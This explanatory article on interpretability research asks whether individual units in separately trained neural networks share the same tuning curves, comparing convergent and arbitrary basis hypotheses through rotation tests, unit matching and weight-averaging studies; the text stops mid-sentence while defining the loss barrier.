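# Do individual units in separately trained neural networks share the same tuning?

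## Units, tuning curves and changes of basis

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. A *unit* is one coordinate of that list, such as a neuron in a simple feed-forward layer, a channel in a network for images, or one dimension of the vector that a language model carries from one processing block to the next. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the *seed*. The seed usually also determines the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce networks with different weights and, in most cases, nearly the same accuracy. Researchers in both machine learning and neuroscience ask whether such networks also contain the same units, in the sense that a unit in one responds to inputs in nearly the same way as some unit in the other.

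The term "tuning curve" comes from neuroscience, where it describes how strongly a neuron responds to each stimulus. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, for example, found neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular orientations. Tuning curves describe neurons less well in brain areas further from the senses, where many neurons respond to several features of a task at once. Some neuroscientists therefore treat the activity of a whole population as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and study the distances between points. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, turn these views into rival predictions about separately trained networks. Under the *convergent basis hypothesis*, networks that start from different weights arrive at similar tuning curves, while under the *arbitrary basis hypothesis* they arrive at similar arrangements of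 points but with the axes turned at random.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that the answer affects which research methods make sense. If the axes are arbitrary, studying single units can reveal nothing that studying random directions would not. But a comparison based only on distances misses part of what the networks share if the axes recur across them.

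### Remixing the units of a layer

Suppose a researcher shows M inputs to a network and records the responses of the N units in one layer. The result is a matrix X with M rows and N columns. Each row is the activation pattern for one input, a point in N-dimensional space. Each column is the *tuning curve* (also called the *response profile*) of one unit, the list of its responses to the M inputs. The *native basis* is the coordinate system in which each axis is one unit of the trained network.

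*Linear remixing* replaces the units by linear combinations of them, which amounts to multiplying X on the right by an N-by-N matrix. A *rotation* is the kind of remixing that keeps all distances between activation patterns. Its matrix Q satisfies QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, and so

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

The entries of XXᵀ are the inner products between the response patterns for pairs of inputs. The squared distance between two patterns is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product, so the distances also stay the same. The columns change, because each column of XQ is a weighted sum of all the original tuning curves, and a random rotation alters every one of them. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with three units and a stimulus that varies along one dimension. The responses trace a curve in three-dimensional space, and rotating that curve preserves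 its shape but gives the three units quite different tuning. The tuning curves therefore determine the geometry but can't be recovered from it. A *rotation-invariant measure* of similarity, which gives the same value after any rotation of the units, cannot detect such differences in tuning.

Suppose a network has two units whose tuning curves over four inputs are u1 = (1, 1, −1, −1) and u2 = (1, −1, 1, −1). The four activation patterns are then (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square with sides of length 2. A second network has the same two units in swapped order. Since u1 and u2 are uncorrelated, each unit in the second network has correlation 1 with its copy in the first network and 0 with the other unit. The average correlation between best-matching units is therefore 1, regardless of the units' order.

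Now rotate the first network's axes by 45 degrees. The new columns are

w1 = (u1 + u2)/√2 = (√2, 0, 0, −√2)

w2 = (u2 − u1)/√2 = (0, −√2, √2, 0)

The activation patterns still form a square with sides of length 2, now standing on one corner. But the correlation between each new axis and each old unit has magnitude 1/√2, or about 0.71. The matched correlation has therefore dropped from 1 to about 0.71, although the distances between patterns have not changed.

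In two dimensions, rotation lowers the best match only mildly. For a rotation by an angle θ, the best match is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, which never falls below 0.71 and averages 0.90 over all angles. With more units, an axis can turn in far more directions, and the best match can be much lower. If two networks share 1,000 units whose responses are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a random rotation Q is applied to one network, the correlation between original unit i and new axis j is the entry of Q in row i and column j. The squares of the 1,000 entries in a row add up to 1, so a typical entry has a size of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. The entries behave almost like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.032. The largest of 1,000 such draws, ignoring sign, is on average about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, so the best match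 for a unit averages about 0.11. The same calculation gives about 0.28 for 100 units and 0.04 for 10,000.

### When a rotation costs little

Those figures assume uncorrelated units, but units in real layers are often correlated. In many layers, a few shared components account for most of the variation in activity. Every mixture of units is then largely a mixture of the same components, and so resembles every other mixture. Suppose the two-unit network receives a fifth input, to which both units respond with a value of 100. The correlation between u1 and u2 rises from 0 to above 0.99. After the 45-degree rotation, w1 still has a correlation above 0.99 with both of them. The units differ on the first four inputs exactly as before, but their large shared response to the fifth outweighs those differences in the correlation.

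De Varda and colleagues ran into this problem with language models, which process text in pieces called tokens. In most of their models, the first token of a sentence, and the last token when it was punctuation or a special symbol, had activations orders of magnitude larger than those of other tokens. The researchers excluded these tokens because they inflated the alignment scores. They still found that in the late layers of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, all units load with the same sign on one shared direction.

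Less extreme sharing of variance among units also raises the match after a random rotation. Suppose that each of 1,000 units owes half its variance to one common component, with the same sign in every unit, and half to a part of its own. If two networks share both the common component and the unit-specific parts, the native match is 1 and the best match after a random rotation is about 0.68, compared with 0.11 for uncorrelated units. If they share only the common component, the native units match at 0.5 and the rotated axes still reach 0.68. Some random mixtures add up the common component across many units while the unit-specific parts partly cancel, so those mixtures contain a purer copy of the common component. A rotated network can therefore score higher than the native one, even though the rotation adds no information.

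Real networks probably have dominant components. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reduced each of a varied set of vision networks to fewer than 10 of its most widely shared dimensions, with little effect on its similarity to human brain activity. A component's share of the variance also doesn't establish how important it is to the task. *Representation Biases* describes large language models whose activity consists mostly of linear features, although the models also represent many nonlinear features weakly. A high correlation between two networks may reflect a few strong components without showing how the remaining units compare.

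Rotation can also have little effect on how well two networks' units match if the activation patterns form an isotropic Gaussian cloud, with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. A rotated copy of the cloud has the same shape as the original, so the shape doesn't single out any set of axes. In the four-point square, by contrast, the responses take only the values 1 and −1 along the native axes but 0, √2 and −√2 along the rotated axes, so anyone given the points alone could tell the two frames apart. If activity is close to an isotropic Gaussian, something else has to align the two networks' axes, such as the networks' operations, the optimizer or a common starting point. Without such a source, the axes are already at a random angle to each other, and another random rotation doesn't make the units match any less well.

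However, isotropy by itself does not preserve an existing match. If two networks share 1,000 uncorrelated Gaussian units that give the same response to every input, the match still falls from 1 to 0.11 as before, because the estimate used only the correlations between units, not the shape of their distribution.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that the arbitrary basis hypothesis holds for the *residual stream* of transformers, the architecture of most current language models. The residual stream is the running vector to which each block adds its output. In McCann's account, independently trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. De Varda and colleagues, however, found a small loss of agreement under rotation in every pair of models they compared. The two findings conflict if the rotation is exactly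 uniform, but much less if it is only nearly uniform. An analysis designed to find one large rotation could easily miss a small, consistent preference for the native axes.

### Privileged, recurring and interpretable

Researchers use *privileged* for several properties of a basis. One concerns how a network is made, another how it compares with other networks, and another how it relates to human concepts. Evidence for any one of these can be mistaken for evidence for the others.

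An *architecturally privileged basis* is one that the network's operations or its optimizer treat differently from other bases. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input of a language model, as an example without such a basis. If all the embeddings are multiplied by a random invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, the model computes the same function in different coordinates. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) makes the same argument for a network of two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Rotating the first layer's output by an orthogonal matrix O changes nothing if the second layer undoes the rotation, since W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. Any unit in such a network could therefore have had countless other tuning curves without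 changing the network's output.

An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. The most common one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so it turns the pattern (1, −1) into (1, 0). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same pattern is (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Rotating back still gives (0, 0), not (1, 0). The nonlinearity in a transformer's feed-forward block acts separately on each hidden unit, or *MLP neuron*, so these neurons form a privileged basis by construction. The residual stream has no such operation, but the optimizer can still treat its coordinates differently. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes the special status of some residual-stream coordinates to Adam, a training algorithm that normalizes updates separately for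 each dimension.

Changing the activation function can also move the privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this directly with new activation functions that favoured directions other than the usual axes. After training, activations clustered only around the new directions. This is good evidence that the network's operations determine where activations cluster, rather than anything inherent in the coordinate axes.

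A *recurring axis* is one whose tuning curve reappears in an independently trained network. Researchers can look for one by comparing two networks on the same inputs, without a hypothesis about what either network represents. De Varda and colleagues distinguish recurrence from the *content* of an axis, meaning its alignment with something interpretable such as sentiment or grammatical number. Testing for content requires a standard from outside the networks.

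In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did an early test of what individual units respond to. They studied the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they marked the image regions that produced its top 0.5% of responses and compared them with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as objects, parts, textures and colours. They counted the unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded a set threshold. Randomly rotating the layer's representation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. Rotation doesn't change what the network can do, because the layers above can first apply the inverse rotation. Interpretability in this layer therefore depends on the choice of axes. The rotation test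 used only one trained network, so it doesn't show whether the same detectors recur in separately trained networks.

None of these properties guarantees another. A basis can matter to one network without recurring in others. Brown and colleagues found that a network's later layers could not recover from a random rotation even after retraining, yet networks trained from different seeds did not converge on a single basis. A privileged basis need not be interpretable either. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors stress that an activation function encourages features to line up with units but does not force them to. *Superposition*, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has units, works against this alignment.

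Axes can also agree across networks without being privileged in any of them. If two linear networks are trained from different seeds but use the same fixed word embeddings, every axis of one network's embedding layer has a perfect match in the other's, yet the argument with M and M⁻¹ still applies to both networks. The axes match because they come from a common source, which is why the independence of the training runs matters so much in these comparisons.

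Axes that recur across networks need not be interpretable to humans. Khosla and Williams found above-chance agreement between units deep in separately trained image classifiers, but noted that most hidden units have no identifiable meaning. Recurrence and interpretability do seem somewhat related. Hebart (2026) reports in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* that, across 162 vision models, dimensions that reappeared in many models tended to be more interpretable than those specific to one model. These dimensions came from decomposing the similarities between objects, so the result applies only indirectly to single units.

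The two-unit network also provides an example of an interpretable axis that does not recur. If the four inputs are photographs of an animal outdoors, an animal indoors, an empty field and an empty room, then u1 responds to animals and u2 to outdoor scenes. If another network has learned w1 and w2 instead, the first network's units are fully interpretable, but neither has a counterpart above 0.71 in the second. If both networks are linear, the architecture does not favor the interpretable axes, because an engineer could swap one pair for the other and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate.

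### The rotation test

A direct test of recurrence compares the match between two networks before and after rotating one of them. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, developed such tests for brain recordings and for image and sound networks, and de Varda and colleagues applied the same procedure to language models. The source network has matrix X, and the target network has matrix Y and K units. Both receive the same inputs, which the researcher divides into a training set and a held-out set.

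Write R(i, j) for the correlation between source unit i and target unit j over the training inputs, and H(i, j) for their correlation over the held-out inputs. Each target unit j gets as its partner the source unit with the strongest training correlation, positive or negative:

m(j) = the unit i for which |R(i, j)| is largest.

The *matching score* is the average held-out correlation between target units and their partners:

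s(X, Y) = (1/K) Σⱼ sign[R(m(j), j)] · H(m(j), j).

The sign factor lets a strong negative correlation count as a match, provided that it is negative on the held-out inputs too.

Without held-out inputs, chance correlations would inflate the score. Suppose the source has 1,000 units, none related to the target, and there are 400 training inputs. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of about 1/√400, or 0.05, and the largest of the 1,000 averages about 0.17. On new inputs, the correlations for pairs chosen this way average zero. The figure of 0.11 for 1,000 rotated units assumes that the researcher can identify each unit's best partner with certainty. With only a few hundred inputs, chance correlations can hide a weak match, so the held-out score would be lower.

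The choice between signed and absolute correlations can alter a result. Khosla and colleagues matched on signed correlations. When de Varda and colleagues tried this, one comparison with brain data became marginal, but their other conclusions held. They traced the change to the late layers of GPT-2 XL, whose native units all load with the same sign on one direction. These units can pair only with targets of that sign, so random mixtures of them, which come in both signs, have an unfair advantage.

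The score also treats source and target differently. Several target units may share a partner, and some source units may have none. This allows comparisons between networks of different widths, but it means a wide source can score highly against very different targets. Khosla and Williams give the example of two three-unit networks with no tuning curves in common and a six-unit network that contains the tuning curves of both. Each small network matches the large one perfectly, although the small ones do not match each other. Their soft matching distance avoids this problem. A rotation does not change the width of the source, so a wide source has an advantage on both native and rotated axes.

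The researcher draws a rotation matrix Q uniformly at random from all rotations of the source's N axes, then applies a fractional power Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. In two dimensions, if Q turns the axes by an angle θ, Q^α turns them by αθ. In N dimensions, any rotation can be split into turns within separate planes, each with its own angle, and Q^α multiplies each angle by α. The source keeps its native basis at α = 0 and is fully rotated at α = 1. Bau and colleagues used the same fractional powers to rotate AlexNet's units. The table below shows how the expected match between two networks with identical units falls as the source is rotated. The two-unit column uses the 45-degree rotation, and the other column uses a random rotation of 1,000 uncorrelated units with equal variance and assumes ample data.

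| α | Two units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

The values for 1,000 units follow the curve sin(πα)/(πα) until the curve falls below the level that the best of 1,000 random partners reaches by chance. Khosla and Williams count a steady decline like this as support for the convergent basis hypothesis. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the line would be flat.

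The *rotated baseline* is the score at α = 1, averaged over several random rotations. The *basis privilege* is the score in the native basis minus this baseline. Despite its name, it measures recurrence, and it can be positive whether or not the architecture favours the native axes or anyone can interpret them. Its size also depends on the data, because strong shared components raise the rotated baseline and so limit how large the difference can be, even when individual units correspond well.

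Comparing the native basis with the *optimal rotation*, the one that gives the highest matching score, shows how much agreement the native axes miss. De Varda and colleagues search for this rotation by starting at the native basis and adjusting the rotation step by step to improve the match. They choose the best step on a separate validation set and then compute the score on held-out inputs. Because the search proceeds by small improvements, it may not reach the best rotation, so the resulting score is an estimate of the highest possible one.

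The ceiling distinguishes cases that the basis privilege alone cannot. With ample data, two networks that share 1,000 uncorrelated units score 1 in the native basis, 0.11 after a random rotation and 1 after the optimal one. If the second network is instead a randomly rotated copy of the first, the pair scores 0.11 in the native basis, 0.11 after a random rotation and 1 after the optimal one. Two networks with unrelated responses score close to zero in all three conditions. The basis privilege is about zero for both the rotated copy and the unrelated pair, and only the score after the optimal rotation shows that the copy contains everything the original does.

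## The first unit-by-unit comparisons of retrained image classifiers

The rotation test combines two kinds of experiment that researchers first ran separately. In 2015 and 2018, two groups trained the same image classifier several times and looked for corresponding units, but without a rotated baseline. In 2013 and 2017, other groups compared a classifier's units with random mixtures of them, but asked only whether people could interpret each. According to de Varda and colleagues' summary, later tests that included a rotated baseline found that the native axes of vision and hearing networks align across systems more reliably than randomly rotated ones.

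### Matching units across four networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained AlexNet four times, each time from different random initial weights. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. In the original design, some layers received input from only half of the previous layer's channels because the network ran on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed this division so that any grouping of units would come from training. The four networks learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and reached validation accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%.

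A unit in this study is a channel, a filter that the network applies at every position in an image. Its tuning curve lists its responses at all positions in all the validation images. A conv1 channel has 55 × 55 positions per image, so its curve has far too many values for chance correlations to matter.

Correlation is also unaffected by differences in scale, which were large. One conv2 unit that responded to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in the first network, while similar units in two of the other networks averaged about 27. A measure based on raw differences would have classed these units as dissimilar.

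For each layer, Li and colleagues computed the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in another, which gives a 96-by-96 matrix for conv1. They then paired the units in two ways. *Semi-matching*, like the matching score, pairs each unit with the unit in the other network that it correlates with most, so several units can share a partner. One-to-one *matching* uses each unit only once, and an algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total correlation. Semi-matching can never give a lower total, because it has fewer restrictions.

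The two methods agreed on most conv1 units, especially the best-matched ones. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the networks have different numbers of units for the same features. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Li and colleagues later found groups that fit this explanation, such as four conv2 units in one network and three in the other that responded to green objects.

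In conv1, the best-matched units had correlations close to 1 with their counterparts, while the worst-matched had correlations of about 0.3. The units that recurred in this layer included detectors for edges at particular angles and for patches of colour. The share of units without a good counterpart rose steeply in the deeper layers, as the table shows. Its last two columns give the errors from predicting each unit from several units at once.

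| Layer | Channels | Units with no match above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Lowest prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

About 80 of the 96 units in conv1 had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, compared with only about 30 of the 384 in conv4. Li and colleagues say that conv1 and conv5 have the highest average correlations, which is hard to reconcile with 75% of conv5 units having no match above 0.5. The counts fit better with their statement that the first two layers are more alike across networks than the last three.

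Li and colleagues interpret the unmatched units as rare features that only some networks learn. But the percentages come from a single pair of networks, so a unit without a counterpart in the second network might have had one in the third or fourth. Nonlinear relationships probably don't explain the poor matches, because the results were similar when Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

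### Predicting a unit from a small group

A unit that matches no single unit in another network may still match a combination of a few units there. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicted each unit's activation in one network from all the units in the same layer of another. They added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. If the prediction stays accurate under a strong penalty, a few units are enough to predict that activation.

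In conv1, penalties up to 0.001 hardly changed the error. At a somewhat stronger penalty, the map used an average of 4.7 units for each prediction and had an error of 0.235. In conv2, a map that used an average of 2.5 units had an error of 0.392, not much above the unpenalized map's 0.372.

These small groups are indirect evidence against the arbitrary basis hypothesis. If one network's conv1 were a random rotation of the other's and the units were uncorrelated, accurately predicting a unit would require nearly all 96 units in the other network, each with a weight of around 0.1. The evidence would be stronger if the units were uncorrelated, because when many units carry similar signals, a few can be enough for an accurate prediction, even in a rotated network.

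The map did poorly in conv3, conv4 and conv5. Given how Li and colleagues scaled the responses, a map with all its weights at zero would probably have an error of about 0.5, and the errors under the strongest penalty were between 0.48 and 0.52. Without a penalty, the errors for conv4 and conv5 were barely lower.

Li and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper layers differed or the fitting had failed. There is some reason to suspect the fitting, because in every layer a light penalty produced a lower error than no penalty, even though the unpenalized map could have used the same weights. The unpenalized map had either overfitted or not reached its best weights after 4,500 training steps. The method may therefore have missed a linear correspondence in the deeper layers.

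Li and colleagues concluded that networks share some individual units and also some small subspaces, though the axes within those subspaces differ between networks. Their evidence for the shared subspaces comes mainly from the first two layers.

### Searching for groups with the same span

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced the search for small groups with a formal definition of when two groups match. They treated each unit's tuning curve as a vector. A group of units spans a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of the group's tuning curves. Two groups from different networks form an *exact match* if they span the same subspace. The definition reflects how networks work, since each unit in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of the units before it and can obtain the same sums from either matching group.

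As a pair, the units u1 and u2 from the earlier example exactly match their rotated versions, w1 and w2, because each unit in one pair is a weighted sum of the units in the other. But no single unit exactly matches another. More generally, a whole layer exactly matches any rotated copy of itself, so the criterion allows wide differences in the choice of axes.

However, it requires very high accuracy. Suppose w2 changes slightly, to w2 + 0.1v, where v = (1, −1, −1, 1) is a pattern that neither u1 nor u2 contains. The correlation between the old and new versions of w2 is 0.995. But u1 and u2 both lie outside the span of w1 and the altered w2, because any sum that includes the altered unit also includes some of v.

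The algorithm of Wang and colleagues starts with all the units and repeatedly discards any that lie outside the span of the other network's remaining units. In this example, it discards u1 and u2, which leaves w1 and the altered w2 with nothing to match. A 10% disturbance in one unit has reduced the match from all four units to none. In real networks, with many more inputs than units, the spans of two layers would normally share nothing unless the layers agreed perfectly in some respect.

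Wang and colleagues therefore also allowed approximate matches, in which the distance from each unit in either group to the other group's span is at most a fraction ε of that unit's length. In the example, 0.1 is the smallest ε at which all four units match.

The tolerance corresponds to a correlation. If two units have mean-centred responses with correlation r, the distance from one response vector to the span of the other is √(1 − r²) times the first vector's length. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a tolerance of 0.44, and the cutoff of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used corresponds to 0.87. A pair of units can easily count as similar in one study and not in the other.

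For each layer, Wang and colleagues found the *maximum match*, the largest pair of groups that satisfies the criterion, and calculated the share of all units that belong to it. They also looked for *simple matches*, which cannot be built from smaller ones, and proved that every match is a union of simple matches. The smaller the simple matches, the closer the agreement is to the level of single units. Two networks with the same units in a different order have simple matches made up of one unit from each network. A layer and a randomly rotated copy of it would normally have only one simple match, the entire layer.

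Wang and colleagues tested two families of convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For each setup, they trained five networks from different initializations and compared every pair. In most convolutional layers, the maximum match contained very few units, and in deep networks almost none. Layers near the input and output were sometimes much more similar. Even there, few of the simple matches were small, so the agreement was between large groups of units rather than individual ones.

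Wang and colleagues argue that accurate networks have to be similar near the output because they give the same answers. Near the input, they argue, each filter has only a few parameters, and low-dimensional spaces overlap more easily. They therefore don't regard the similarity at either end as a sign that the networks learned the same features. The last layers of a less accurate VGG network trained on ImageNet showed no such similarity, which supports their explanation for the output.

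These results count against more than the convergent basis hypothesis, because the networks must also have differed in ways that no rotation could undo. A layer and its rotated copy would have had a maximum match containing every unit. But the criterion gives a unit that barely varies the same weight as one that dominates the layer. Two layers can therefore have nearly the same distances between activation patterns and still fail to match, if most of the disagreement is in weakly active units. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching was the wrong way to compare them.

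### Are random directions as interpretable as units?

The early rotation tests compared individual units with random mixtures of units to see whether the individual units meant more to a human observer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they did not. The paper is better known for discovering adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies them.

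At the time, researchers often interpreted a unit by looking at the images that activated it most strongly. Szegedy and colleagues did this for both units and random directions, which are weighted sums of a layer's units with random weights. They tested a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and then AlexNet. In the digit network, the top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke. The top images for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for units and for random directions also seemed to form meaningful groups. The researchers judged these groupings by eye, without a score or count.

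Random directions may have done so well because of how a trained classifier arranges images. Images with similar activation patterns get similar responses along every direction, whether that direction is a single unit or random. If a layer places similar images close together, the most extreme images along any direction will tend to be neighbours and so look alike, whether or not the units have special tuning.

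Bau and colleagues tested the same claim by counting concept detectors instead of relying on visual judgement. Their labels covered 1,197 concepts. They scored overlap as the area shared by a unit's strong responses and a label, divided by the total area that either covered, and set the threshold for a detector at 0.04. For example, if a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label covers 9,000 and the two share 400, the score is just under 0.042 and the unit counts as a detector. A detector can therefore miss most of a concept, and more than half of its strong responses can fall outside it.

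In this test, a full random rotation of conv5 cut the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet objects. The number fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which had started with more detectors. Szegedy and colleagues had also tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, so the difference between scenes and objects can't explain the disagreement with their result.

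A more likely explanation is that the two tests covered different amounts of each unit's behaviour. A row of ten digits is 0.1% of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, and Szegedy and colleagues noted that their analysis did not explain a network's behaviour on the rest of its inputs. The overlap score uses a unit's strongest responses across the whole collection, and it falls when those responses land outside the labelled regions or miss many of them. Zhou and colleagues found mixtures of units for which the two methods disagree. The top images for one mixture that detected heads looked highly consistent, but its overlap score was lower than the best single unit's.

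The count may understate how interpretable some rotated axes are, because it excludes directions that respond to something coherent but absent from the 1,197 labels. It also includes each concept only once, so the total falls if many rotated axes respond to the same few concepts, even when each axis has a clear meaning.

Human judgements partly support the automatic labels used in the count. For conv5 units that people found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. On balance, the count is better evidence than the rows of images, because it could have shown a difference in either direction and covers far more of each unit's responses.

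Zhou and colleagues also confirmed experimentally that a rotation hardly affects accuracy. They rotated the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the layers above. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without a rotation. Brown and colleagues found that later layers could not recover from a rotation, but they rotated the values before the nonlinearity, which then discarded information along the new axes. In AlexNet the rotation came after the nonlinearity, so the next layer's weights could undo it.

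Bau and colleagues also trained the scene network three more times from new random weights and found a similar number of detectors each time. This is evidence that the amount of interpretable tuning recurs, but not that the same units do, since two networks can have equally many detectors for different concepts. Even two detectors for the same concept can have quite different tuning curves, because the threshold requires so little overlap.

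### The missing baseline

Li and colleagues compared units across training runs, but their counts are hard to interpret without a rotated baseline. If two networks had identical, uncorrelated units and one network were randomly rotated, the best match for a unit would have an average correlation of about 0.28 with the 96 units of conv1 and 0.16 with the 384 units of conv4. A correlation of 0.4 in conv4 would therefore be strong evidence of a recurring axis, but it falls below Li and colleagues' cutoff for a match.

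But real units are correlated, so the baseline could be much higher. In the earlier example with one component common to all units, rotated axes matched at 0.68. In a layer like that, even a match of 0.6 would not be evidence for the native axes. The cutoff of 0.5 could therefore understate recurrence in one layer and overstate it in another.

In 2023, Khosla and Williams compared pairs of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. In both an early and a late layer, the units matched best in the native basis, and the match declined gradually as they rotated the basis further. In the same year, Brown and colleagues concluded that networks trained from different seeds do not converge on a single basis. Both findings can be right, since units can match better than rotated axes and still be far from identical.

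## A basis that matters but does not converge

Brown and colleagues found that a trained image classifier depends heavily on its own axes, but that classifiers trained from different seeds have different axes. Their comparison across seeds is the strongest evidence so far against the convergent basis hypothesis. It also challenged earlier work on merging networks, which had seemed to show that wide networks learn the same units in a different order.

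### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

Brown and colleagues trained a Myrtle-CNN, a small convolutional network, to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then multiplied the first layer's *pre-activations*, the values that enter its nonlinearity, by a random orthogonal matrix O, froze the rotated layer and retrained everything above it. Next they rotated the retrained second layer, froze the first two layers and retrained the rest, and they continued this way up the network.

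In a linear network, the next layer could undo the rotation, but with ReLU, later layers can't reverse some of its effects. In the earlier example, a 45-degree rotation made ReLU turn the pattern (1, −1) into (0, 0) instead of (1, 0). The rotation also makes ReLU turn (2, −2) into (0, 0) instead of (2, 0), so no later layer can tell the two patterns apart.

The rotated layer doesn't discard more than the original one. With two units, ReLU sends a quarter of the plane to (0, 0) whichever way the axes point. But training has adjusted the original weights so that the classifier doesn't need the distinctions ReLU removes, while a random rotation may remove distinctions it does need. In a wide layer, ReLU rarely erases a whole pattern, but weighted sums of the rotated units' outputs can still only approximate the original responses, because each original response bends where that unit's input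 crosses zero and the sums bend in other places. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) build on this point in *Contravariance Theory* to prove a theorem about when the units of two networks must match.

Retraining did not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell significantly, dropping further as the rotations reached later layers. When Brown and colleagues instead froze the same number of layers at random weights and trained only the layers above, the error rose by a similar amount. A rotation preserves all the distances between pre-activation patterns, so the damage came from ReLU acting along the wrong axes, which made most of what training had added to these layers useless to the rest of the network.

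Damage accumulates in this procedure because each retrained layer builds on rotated ones. But the error also rose significantly when the researchers rotated and froze one layer at a time, again more so for deeper layers. The smaller effect in the first few layers fits earlier work they cite, in which random features could replace a vision network's early layers with little loss of performance.

The experiment shows that a randomly chosen basis is a bad one, but there could still be many good bases besides the native one that a random rotation is very unlikely to produce. Training networks from new seeds is a way to look for them.

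### Pairing units as networks widen

To compare two seeds, Brown and colleagues used *permutation correlation*. If A(i) is the response of unit i in one network and B(j) the response of unit j in the other, it is the highest total that any one-to-one pairing p can reach:

max over p of Σᵢ Cov[A(i), B(p(i))].

They report it on a scale where a value near 1 means the layers are almost identical except for the order of their units, and average it across layers. Li and colleagues had earlier paired units using the same kind of assignment.

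The networks were ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10, at widths from normal to 32 times normal. The final block has 64 channels at normal width and 2,048 in the widest network. In the limit of infinite width, the random starting weights make no difference, and two networks trained from different seeds should arrive at the same basis. If networks of practical size were approaching this limit, permutation correlation should rise with width, but it stayed nearly constant.

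Brown and colleagues took their setup from *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022), which reports a typical correlation of about 0.4 between paired units. At that correlation, a unit accounts for only 16% of its partner's variance.

Training did not make the networks' units more similar either. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks had a higher permutation correlation than two trained ones. Brown and colleagues took this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of units.

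### Averaging the weights of two networks

The apparent evidence for convergence in wide networks came from *weight averaging*, which combines two networks by taking the mean of each pair of corresponding weights. Averaging the networks directly usually fails because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose the first unit in one network detects horizontal edges and the second detects vertical edges, while another network has the same detectors in the opposite order. Averaging then produces two identical units, each half horizontal and half vertical.

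Reordering the units first can fix this without changing what either network computes. If P is a permutation matrix, which only changes the order of coordinates, then

ReLU(PWz + Pb) = P · ReLU(Wz + b),

because ReLU treats every coordinate alike. The next layer can undo the reordering by multiplying its weights by Pᵀ. A rotation has no such property, which is why the Myrtle-CNN could not recover. The number of possible reorderings is enormous, about 10 to the power of 55,109 for a ResNet50.

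*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives three ways to order the units. *Activation matching* pairs units with similar responses. *Weight matching* uses no data and pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, improving one layer's order at a time until nothing changes. The third method, which takes the most computation, searches directly for an order that gives the averaged network a low loss.

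Researchers judge the result by the *loss barrier*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of the two networks after reordering, and L the loss. The barrier is

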